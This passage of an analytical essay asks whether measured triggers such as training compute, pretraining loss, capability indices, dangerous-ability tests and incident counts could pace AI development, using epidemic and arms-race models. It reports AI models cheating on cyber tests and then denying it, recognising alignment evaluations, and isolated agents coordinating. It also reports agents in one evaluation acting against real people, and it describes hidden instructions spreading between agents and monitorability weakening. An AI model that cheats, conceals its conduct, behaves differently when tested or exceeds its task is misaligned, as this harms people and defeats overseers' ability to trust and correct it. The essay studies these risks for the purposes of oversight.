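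AI agents could pass on harm in a similar way. An attacker might hide instructions in a message that lead each agent that receives it to send it on to other agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents which should have been isolated from each other had communicated and coordinated. Coordination isn't infection, but both need a route from one agent to another. Agents that work across the internet may have far more contacts than an office PC did in 1993, so the old finding of slow, local spread may not apply to them.

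In *Interdependent Security* (2003), the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied how this kind of connection affects people's incentive to protect themselves. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen bags for bombs. Screening finds bombs in bags that passengers check in with the airline, but not in bags transferred from other airlines, because there is no time to screen those. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a transferred bag.

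In the numerical example, an unscreened bag checked in with the airline has a 20 percent chance of causing a loss, and a bag from an unprotected partner has a 10 percent chance. The loss is 1,000 and screening costs 185. The table shows the expected cost to one airline.

| | The other airline screens | The other airline doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| This airline doesn't | 200 | 280 |

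Each airline wants to screen if the other does and not otherwise. Both could therefore end up paying 185, or both could end up with an expected loss of 280, and neither would gain by changing course alone. This happens whenever the cost of screening, c, satisfies

pL(1 − q) < c < pL

where L is the loss, p is the probability of a loss from the airline's own bags, and q is the probability of one from the other airline's bags. Outside this range, both screen or neither does.

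Kunreuther and Heal say that computer networks are similar, because a virus that reaches one machine can easily reach the rest. Suppose each unprotected machine has a 5 percent chance of letting in an attacker, who then damages every machine on the network. Protecting a standalone machine lowers its owner's risk by 5 percentage points. On a network with 19 other unprotected machines, it lowers the risk by only 1.9 points, and with 99 others, by 0.03 points. The arithmetic is the same for Kremer's people with 20 partners, who gain little by giving up one.

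A person has hardly any reason to get vaccinated if everybody else is, whereas an airline has the most reason to screen when all the others do. If a rule got every airline to screen, they could therefore all keep screening after the government stopped enforcing it. For AI systems that can infect each other, this favours a permanent security standard over a limit that comes and goes with the measured danger.

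How far an attack spreads also depends on what each system can reach. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, the damage from a breach grows with the access and authority a firm gives its AI, such as permission to read customer data or act without approval. A very capable model that can only read one folder may therefore endanger a firm's customers less than a mediocre model with an administrator's password. The paper assumes that firms give more authority to more capable models but stresses that they don't have to. It cites a 2026 survey in which 74 percent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed.

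### Harm from pushing rivals to move faster

A developer that speeds up may give its rivals a reason to do the same. This is likely when the winner gets much more than the runner-up, when cutting corners saves time, and when the race is close enough for the time saved to matter.

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to its safety level s, in which case the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the winner. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0.

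Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

s = μ/(en)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. The next table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 1, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

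| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Disaster is least likely when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. Real developers have a fair idea of how good their own models are, so the last two columns are more realistic. With these numbers, publishing everyone's capability is no more dangerous than each team knowing only its own, and is sometimes safer. Publishing is more dangerous when enmity is at its highest and skill matters more than corner-cutting. A trigger based on public capability tests would also reveal each team's capability, so it could raise or lower the risk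 in the same way.

The teams in this model take risks, even though a disaster would be as bad for them as for everyone else, because losing is also bad for them. With zero enmity, every team would choose full safety.

A race between two states can become less dangerous as the one behind catches up. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can deploy a risky technology early or wait until they understand it better. The state that is behind waits if it is only moderately hostile or has little chance of winning. If it is very hostile and not far behind, it cuts corners to gamble for the lead, but the shared risk falls if it catches up. They also find that making a technology safer can partly or wholly backfire, because states become willing to deploy versions they would otherwise have avoided.

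*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence for this. Players tended to base their choices on whether their opponent had just played safe, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. But they were playing a simple game, and companies may behave differently because they have lawyers, investors and much more to lose.

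Competition can also lead firms to release earlier, even if none of them skips a precaution. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms whose products improve the longer they wait. Suppose quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t), profits are worth 10 percent less for each year of delay, and the first firm to release gets 60 percent of the market. A firm with no rival would wait about 2.4 years, until quality reached 91 percent of its maximum. With a rival, each firm would rather release after about nine months, when quality is 51 percent of its maximum, than let the other go first.

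Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate this contest for the market from the externality. In the model, three labs share the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all their businesses. Each lab counts only its own third of the loss, and each also wants to finish first. When they race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. When they follow a common limit on research, chosen to suit the three labs jointly, they take 69 months and the chance is 4 percent. The racing figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and aren't estimates of the actual risk.

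Gan attributes 65 percent of the difference in risk to the contest and the rest to the externality, averaged over the two orders in which these causes can be removed. The contest's share falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. Making each lab pay for the harm it does to the others would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. The common limit also reflects only the labs' losses, so it probably allows a faster pace than society would choose.

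*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in anyone's interest, arguing that its supporters may overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A developer that believed this would slow down for its own sake, but only if it also believed that its rivals agreed, or at least that they couldn't gain much by going ahead alone.

The race between AI developers is closer to McAdams's parties, where each guest's choice depends on who else is going, than to the spread of a virus. One developer's haste can spread to another, but each developer decides how to respond and may give up, whereas an infected person doesn't decide whether to become infectious. Haste also harms the public only through what developers then build or release.

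### Rising capability raises the gain too

People stay at home when infection rises because a meal in a restaurant becomes more dangerous but no more enjoyable. Greater AI capability may make deployment more dangerous, but it also increases the gain from deploying.

In the example with 1,000 households, suppose a new model is twice as useful and twice as harmful. Households will pay $200 for it, and each user costs the developer 40 cents. The harm to others doubles from $200 to $400 per user, but the developer has just as much reason to sell as before and no financial reason to be more careful.

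Firms sometimes limit their use of AI because a breach would hurt them directly. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, firms with high breach costs at first use AI less as it becomes more capable, then use it more. A hospital company's use falls from 1.50 to 1.00 on the paper's scale as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then rises to 1.68 when capability reaches 5. For a retailer, whose breaches cost about a third as much, use rises throughout.

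Even the cautious firms use more AI than is best for society. The table compares how much AI each firm uses at a capability of 2 with how much a regulator would allow if it could limit AI use but not make firms spend more on security. Without any risk of breaches, every firm would choose a usage level of 4.

| Industry | Harm to others, as a share of the firm's own loss | Firm's choice | Best for society |
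|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 30% | 2.62 | 2.26 |
| Manufacturing and other industry | 50% | 1.98 | 1.22 |
| Finance | 100% | 1.84 | 0.26 |
| Healthcare | 150% | 1.00 | 0 |

The relative breach costs come from IBM data, but the shares in the second column are illustrative, and the last column depends heavily on them. The zero for healthcare results from these assumptions and is not a reason to ban AI in hospitals. The paper's more useful finding is that firms can cut back on AI and still deploy too much of it.

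Acemoglu and Lensman similarly find that firms in their model eventually adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster, as society should, because they expect to lose more from a disaster than they earn from the technology. If the firms expected to bear only a small part of the damage, they would not slow down. A company whose own files are at risk is better placed to notice the danger than a developer whose product helps someone defraud strangers.

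### What holds developers back

The most direct cost developers face when their products do harm is liability, which makes them pay for damage after it happens. In the example with 20 cents of harm, a developer liable for $200 per user wouldn't sell access for $100. Guerreiro and colleagues show that liability is enough if the developer and society agree about the danger. But a developer that thinks the harm is 5 cents expects to pay $50 and sells anyway. Developers in the model are more optimistic than society. A regulator can't simply ask them what they believe, because they would have an incentive to pretend to be pessimistic if this lowered their taxes.

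Liability also fails when the damage is larger than the company can pay, or when nobody can prove which model caused it. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour compulsory testing on a limited number of users, after which a regulator approves or withdraws the system. Kunreuther and Heal warn in an early version of their paper that liability and insurance won't necessarily produce enough protection against harm that spreads between firms.

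A bad reputation could cost a developer its customers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers that ignore safety as moving faster and gaining a larger share of the market, but losing all their customers if caught. Suppose an unsafe developer works twice as fast as a safe rival and so gets two-thirds of the market. If it has a 25 percent chance of getting caught, its expected share falls to half, the same as if it had been safe. Below 25 percent, ignoring safety gives it a larger expected share, even before counting the money it saves on precautions. Reputation therefore works best for accidents that make the news and can be traced to one company.

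Customers' caution mainly reduces harm to themselves. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, people pay less for a system that might manipulate them, but not for one that might harm their neighbours. The developer therefore has a reason to limit the risk of manipulation, but this incentive disappears if customers don't notice they are being manipulated.

Finally, an accident may hurt the developer itself. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that a developer that skips precautions risks a setback that affects only itself, and that the risk rises the more often it skips them. Private caution works best in this case, which leaves out harm to others. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster hits the developer along with everyone else, and a developer's fear of losing the race can still outweigh its fear of disaster.

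Voluntary restraint has a mixed record. Qi reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause the scaling or deployment of new models when its safety measures lagged behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals kept going. Yet two months later, the company kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale. Guerreiro and colleagues see this as the kind of voluntary beta test their model predicts, although Anthropic was also waiting for safeguards against known dangers.

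It seems easier for a company to hold back one release than to slow its overall pace. It can still sell its other models and work on the next one, but if it slows its research, it may fall behind its rivals. In Gan's model, if one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that covered all three labs. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and, as Gan notes, doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

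### Which state variable the harm depends on

The first half of premise 1 seems right. Developers and firms that use AI don't bear all the harm they cause, and none of the counterweights is strong enough to make them do so in general. The second half says the harm to others grows as the state gets worse, but it isn't obvious what the state is for AI.

Capability is the usual candidate for measuring the danger, but models differ on whether more of it means more or less harm. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that better technology does more damage, while Qi assumes that it does less, because a firm that takes longer releases a more polished and safer product. Both could be right about different harms. A better model may make fewer mistakes when it handles a patient's records and also be more useful to someone who wants to steal them.

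Even when capability does raise the danger, it isn't the only thing that matters. Gan writes the danger per month as

[h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S)

where F is capability, F′ is how fast it is rising, and S is what researchers have learned about safety. The functions h and k give the danger of having a model at that level and of moving beyond it. With the numbers Gan uses, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been. Two developers with equally capable models, one of which had done two more years of such research, would therefore differ in danger by a factor of about eight, even at the same speed.

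This formula still describes one developer and one kind of catastrophe. The harm from misuse also depends on who has access. The harm from attacks that spread also depends on how many other systems are unprotected and what each can reach. In an epidemic, the share of people infected is at least a sensible starting point for estimating how much harm a contact does to others. But an hour's use of the same AI model could be almost harmless in a hospital's scheduling office and very harmful if the user is a criminal, even though the model's capability score is the same in both cases.

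## What an AI trigger can measure

The argument's second premise is that an indicator tracks the danger closely and early enough for a restriction to help. With AI, the earliest indicators are the least closely related to harm. A developer knows how much computing power a model will need before training starts, but has to test the finished model to find out what it can do, and learns of some dangers only after an accident. Companies also do most of the measuring and lose money if a trigger goes off, so it matters how easily they could influence the result.

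### Computing power

Training compute is the number of calculations that go into training a model. A large training run needs so many chips and so much electricity that a company would struggle to hide it. A regulator could also act before the model exists. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and the former US threshold of 10^26 both use this measure.

However, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute every year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today with only 10^25 about 15 months later, and the new model would fall below a threshold of 10^26.

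Some of the best models already fall below that threshold. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. A regulator without access to company records could therefore misjudge both a model's training compute and what it indicates about the model.

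### Pachocki's proposal for a limit on loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different indicator in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It measures how well a model predicts text. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.

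*Pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity, describes the result of the first stage. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the average over all N tokens in a test text:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, the loss would be 0.69.

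GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The typical probability the models assign to the correct token has therefore risen from about 37 percent to at least 45 percent. These seemingly small improvements came with fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently new results on open maths problems.

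Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning. The essay doesn't set a level or date for the first limit. But Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

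A general indicator is useful because a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon can't detect an ability nobody thought of, whereas a falling loss is at least a sign that something new may be coming. That sign is vague, though. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

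Like Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview, the limit would end when protection improves rather than when the danger falls. The necessary protection may be getting harder to achieve. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

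### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he gave three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

First, loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives figures from Kaplan's post, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article. The last column is Anthropic's index of overall capability.

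| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same problem on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

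Loss would have been a particularly poor guide in the years when companies relied most on reinforcement learning. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how companies made little progress scaling up pretraining and instead gave pretrained models much more reinforcement learning, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they were released almost three years apart.

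The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a developer can change the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. A company facing a binding limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, expects this to be easy, with only trivial damage to the abilities the company cares about. The company could, for instance, leave out the training data that most resembles the test text. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most other indicators, but agrees that a company could game it fairly easily if it tried.

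Even honest companies can report different losses for equally good predictions because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with the values of −ln p adding up to 117 for each. If one company's software splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other's splits it into 180, the losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65. The second model would already be past the range that Pachocki is worried about. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit.

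Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this isn't hard, and they seem to be right, because one could divide by the number of characters instead. Choosing the test text is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not how low they are. A shared text would solve this only as long as nobody trained on it or deliberately avoided training on similar text.

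The third drawback is leakage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the worry that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would leave them time to find better training methods. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model may learn to get them in ways that nobody intended. American diners who switched from restaurants to supermarkets in 2020 probably moved somewhere safer, but a switch from pretraining to reinforcement learning might not make AI development safer.

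These objections apply to a limit based on loss alone, which Pachocki didn't propose. Kaplan would track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic is willing to share such data with OpenAI and others. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives figures on how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee Anthropic's agents, and how the company allocates compute.

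Outsiders can't easily check indicators like these. METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to take the most important part of the indicator on trust.

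### What a reporting delay does when loss falls faster

Until this year, a limit on loss could have worked even with slow reporting. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed for METR the scores OpenAI had published for 13 models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

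In an epidemic, cases multiply during a delay. Loss has fallen along roughly straight lines, so the overshoot is simply the rate multiplied by the delay:

| Delay between crossing the limit and stopping | Overshoot at the old rate | Overshoot at the new rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| 3 months | 0.006 | 0.039 |
| 6 months | 0.011 | 0.078 |

At the new rate, the loss would fall more during a three-month delay than it did from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. It would have taken about 11 months to cross Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 at the old rate, but takes less than seven weeks at the new one. A company that reported quarterly could therefore be above the range in one report and below it in the next. To keep the loss from falling below 0.70 with a three-month delay, regulators would now need a trigger of about 0.74, compared with 0.706 before. Epidemic restrictions need an earlier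 trigger for the same reason when a faster-spreading variant of a virus appears.

The developer can measure loss during training, so it faces little delay. The delay comes mainly from telling others and getting them to act. OpenAI published all 13 scores at once in November 2026, years after it had trained some of the models. It also reported a lower loss for an internal model. A rule that applied only at release would not yet cover that model.

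Nobody knows whether the new rate will last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. If so, the rate may soon fall again. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested the change is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test data are limited.

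OpenAI's loss data break with their earlier trend, but two capability indices do not. On 5 December, METR hypothesised that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely moving. A trigger that responded to faster progress would therefore have gone off in 2024 if it used Epoch AI's index and in 2026 if it used OpenAI's loss.

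### Capability indices

A capability index combines many tests into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method that Anthropic adapted, explains that it uses item response theory, a technique also used for school exams. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability

1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the test's difficulty, 73 percent of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 88 percent when it is two units higher. Fitting the formula to many models and tests puts them all on one scale, even if no model has taken every test. Published scores such as 127 or 149 use a rescaled version of this scale.

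An index includes the gains from reinforcement learning that loss doesn't measure. It is available later than loss, because testers need a model far enough along in training to attempt the tasks, but it can still be available before release. The score is also uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, so a trigger at 155 might or might not have applied to it.

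An overall score can also rank models in the wrong order for a particular danger. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable scores 167. A trigger set at 165 would stop only Astra if it were based on the overall score, and only Fable if it were based on the software score. The software score is probably more relevant if the worry is AI that speeds up AI research.

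The choice of tests also affects trends. Epoch AI checked four measures for faster progress and found none in the one based on WeirdML V2, which allows models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on this kind of task. A company that wanted a low score could choose tests with few attempts and no tools.

Tests also stop being informative once models pass nearly all of them. If a model solves every task, the testers learn only that its ability is well above the hardest one. METR's latest survey, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The measurements a trigger depends on therefore get worse just as the danger may be rising.

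### Tests for specific dangerous abilities

Company safety frameworks mostly test for specific abilities that could lead directly to harm, rather than using general scores. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body, describes the most realistic kind of test. For biological weapons, novices work through a simulated version of the main steps, some with the AI model and some without, and the testers compare how many succeed in each group.

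The 2025 versions of the three best-known frameworks show how companies turn such results into rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model is at the High level in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI must then have safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it needs them during development too. For AI that improves itself, one sign of the Critical level is that, for several months, generational improvements like the one from o1 to o3 take a fifth of the time they took in 2024. The framework rightly calls this a lagging indicator, because the dangerous speed-up would have been going on for months before the trigger was reached.

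Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows for delay by setting an alert threshold on its tests, meant to warn the company before a model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic went further in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out.

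The burden of proof can matter more than the threshold. Suppose 4 of 40 novices succeed at a simulated attack without a model, and 10 of another 40 succeed with one. The model seems to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 31 points. The company could sell this model under a rule that restricts models only once tests have shown them to be dangerous, but not under one that restricts them until tests have shown them to be safe. A much larger trial could settle the question, but the company might have a newer model by the time it finished.

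These tests have the clearest connection to harm, though they measure only the model's part in it. They don't show how many people would try to misuse the model or whether other defences would stop them. Each test also covers only the danger its designers had in mind.

### Models that may know they are being tested

Unlike a virus, which doesn't spread less in people who are about to be tested, an AI model might behave differently in an evaluation, either because it recognises the situation or because it finds a way to score well without doing the task.

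Cheating seems to be common. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. A model that finds the answer instead of breaking into the target gets a score that overstates its hacking ability, so cheating can cause a false alarm. Cheating may also reveal something worrying that the score doesn't capture.

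The greater risk is that a model recognises a test and hides what it would otherwise do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model misbehaves rather than how capable it is. This makes good behaviour in such a test much weaker evidence of how the model would behave outside it, though the result doesn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test.

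Suppose AISI ran 1,000 such tests and saw no misbehaviour. If the model never suspected a test, AISI could be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 percent of such situations. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and its true rate of misbehaviour in such cases could still be as high as 7 percent. The real uncertainty could be greater, since a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

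Capability tests have a related weakness. They can show that a model can do something, but a failure could mean that it can't, that it wasn't trying or that the testers didn't give it the right tools. A company close to a trigger would have little reason to find out which, so a trigger that depends on capability tests needs testers who are rewarded for getting the highest score they can.

Testing can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access because real attackers would have it, and a safer test would probably have been less realistic. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says AISI was ready to resume most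 evaluation activity around the start of October. Any trigger that relied on the paused tests would have had no new data during the pause.

### Counting incidents

Incidents are the closest AI equivalent to reported infections, because they are cases of harm or near-harm that have already happened. They include dangers that nobody thought to test for, and they reflect how people actually use a model. But they appear later than any other indicator, and the number found depends on how hard people look.

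A company that improves its monitoring will count more incidents even if its agents behave as before, just as more Covid-19 testing finds more cases. Under a fixed trigger, the company would be penalized for the improvement. California could adjust its case rates because it knew how many tests each county had done, but there is no agreed measure of how much effort AI companies put into looking for incidents.

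Disclosure adds another distortion. If a report leads to a restriction that costs a company $100 million, and an incident it conceals has a 20 percent chance of coming out, concealment pays unless getting caught would cost more than $500 million in total. In general, the cost of getting caught has to exceed

cost of reporting / chance of exposure

Minor incidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover would need the most disproportionate penalties. Aviation partly avoids this problem by separating reports from punishment. Under a confidential system run by NASA, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can avoid some penalties. With an AI trigger based on voluntary reports, each honest report would instead bring the company closer to a restriction.

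California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The original version of the federal FRONTIER Act, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), would have done so nationally. Mandatory reporting should make incident counts more complete, but mostly for incidents that the company has noticed and an auditor could discover.

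Health officials can avoid both problems by testing people at random. If they test 10,000 randomly chosen people and 100 are infected, between about 0.8 and 1.2 percent of the population is infected, however many people with symptoms go for a test. AI companies could do something similar for everyday misbehaviour by having outside reviewers examine a random sample of their agents' work. The rate of misbehaviour in that sample would be a better trigger than a count of reports, provided that the reviewers could recognise misbehaviour.

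Random sampling doesn't work for a catastrophe that has never happened. Three years without a catastrophe are compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with an average rate of one a year. Those years also involved weaker models, so they are even less informative about the next model. Near misses are more frequent, but estimating the risk from them requires knowing how many occur for every catastrophe. Epidemiologists can estimate the ratio of deaths to infections because they have observed many of both.

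### Triggers in the bills before Congress

American lawmakers have mostly avoided choosing an indicator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth bill, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

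| Bill | What would set off a restriction | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | A model seems unacceptably dangerous, or there is an emergency | Block release or order a halt |
| MONITOR Act | A company wants to release an advanced model | Refuse approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government judges a model to be dangerous | Block the model |
| Lieu's bill | Certain emergencies | Order a shutdown |

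These triggers are judgements or events, not numbers like Germany's 100 cases per 100,000. They are harder to game than a single score and let officials respond to unexpected dangers. But they are also less predictable, and companies or politicians may pressure whoever decides. The MONITOR Act would not need a trigger, because an advanced model could not be sold without approval.

The bills also differ in who measures the models. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organisations. Either arrangement would be better than having a company measure its own model and then decide whether to restrict it.

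The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a limit that depends on a measured state. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or what goes into developing them. The regulator would have to choose an indicator, and indicators can disagree. Measured by OpenAI's loss, growth in 2026 was seven times as fast as before, but on the two capability indices METR discussed, it continued on its earlier trend.

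A threshold written into the law today could also be out of date before it took effect. Emergency halts would be available almost immediately, but most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to come into force. If the loss of OpenAI's models kept falling at its recent rate, it would drop by about 0.23 over those 18 months, roughly as much as it has since GPT-3.5.

### How far the second premise holds

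The premise is most plausible for limits on external release that depend on specific abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Testers may still miss something, but they can simulate this harm fairly closely, and the company can withhold the model from customers until they finish.

Tests of a model's abilities are a much less plausible trigger for limits on training or internal use than for limits on release. By the time the tests can be run, the model already exists and may be in use inside the company. Compute and loss can be measured earlier, but models with the same compute or loss can have very different abilities. A trigger based on these measures would need a wide safety margin and would sometimes stop harmless models.

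Regulators would also have few chances to correct a badly chosen trigger. Austin's task force could check its assumptions against hospital admissions every day. By contrast, OpenAI's published record of loss covers 13 models over about four years, and there is no catastrophe to compare them with.

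## Whether restricting AI activity lowers the risk or delays it

A trigger that goes off in time helps only if the restriction then lowers the danger or gives time to build lasting protection (premise 3), and if people and firms don't respond in ways that undo this (premise 4). A lockdown can make infection rarer, but a limit on AI deployment doesn't reduce AI capability, so its lasting effect depends on how protection changes while the limit is in force.

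### A simple model of the difference

The following model is an illustration built for this comparison, not one from the literature. It writes the risk in any month as

risk = deployment × potential harm per use / protection

Deployment is how much people use AI. Potential harm per use rises with capability, and doubling protection halves the average harm per use.

Suppose potential harm grows by 10 percent a month and protection by 4 percent. Risk then grows by about 5.8 percent a month, so if it starts at 100, it reaches 140 after six months. If a government halves deployment for those six months, risk starts at 50 and rises to 70. When the limit ends, risk jumps to 140, the level it would have reached without the limit.

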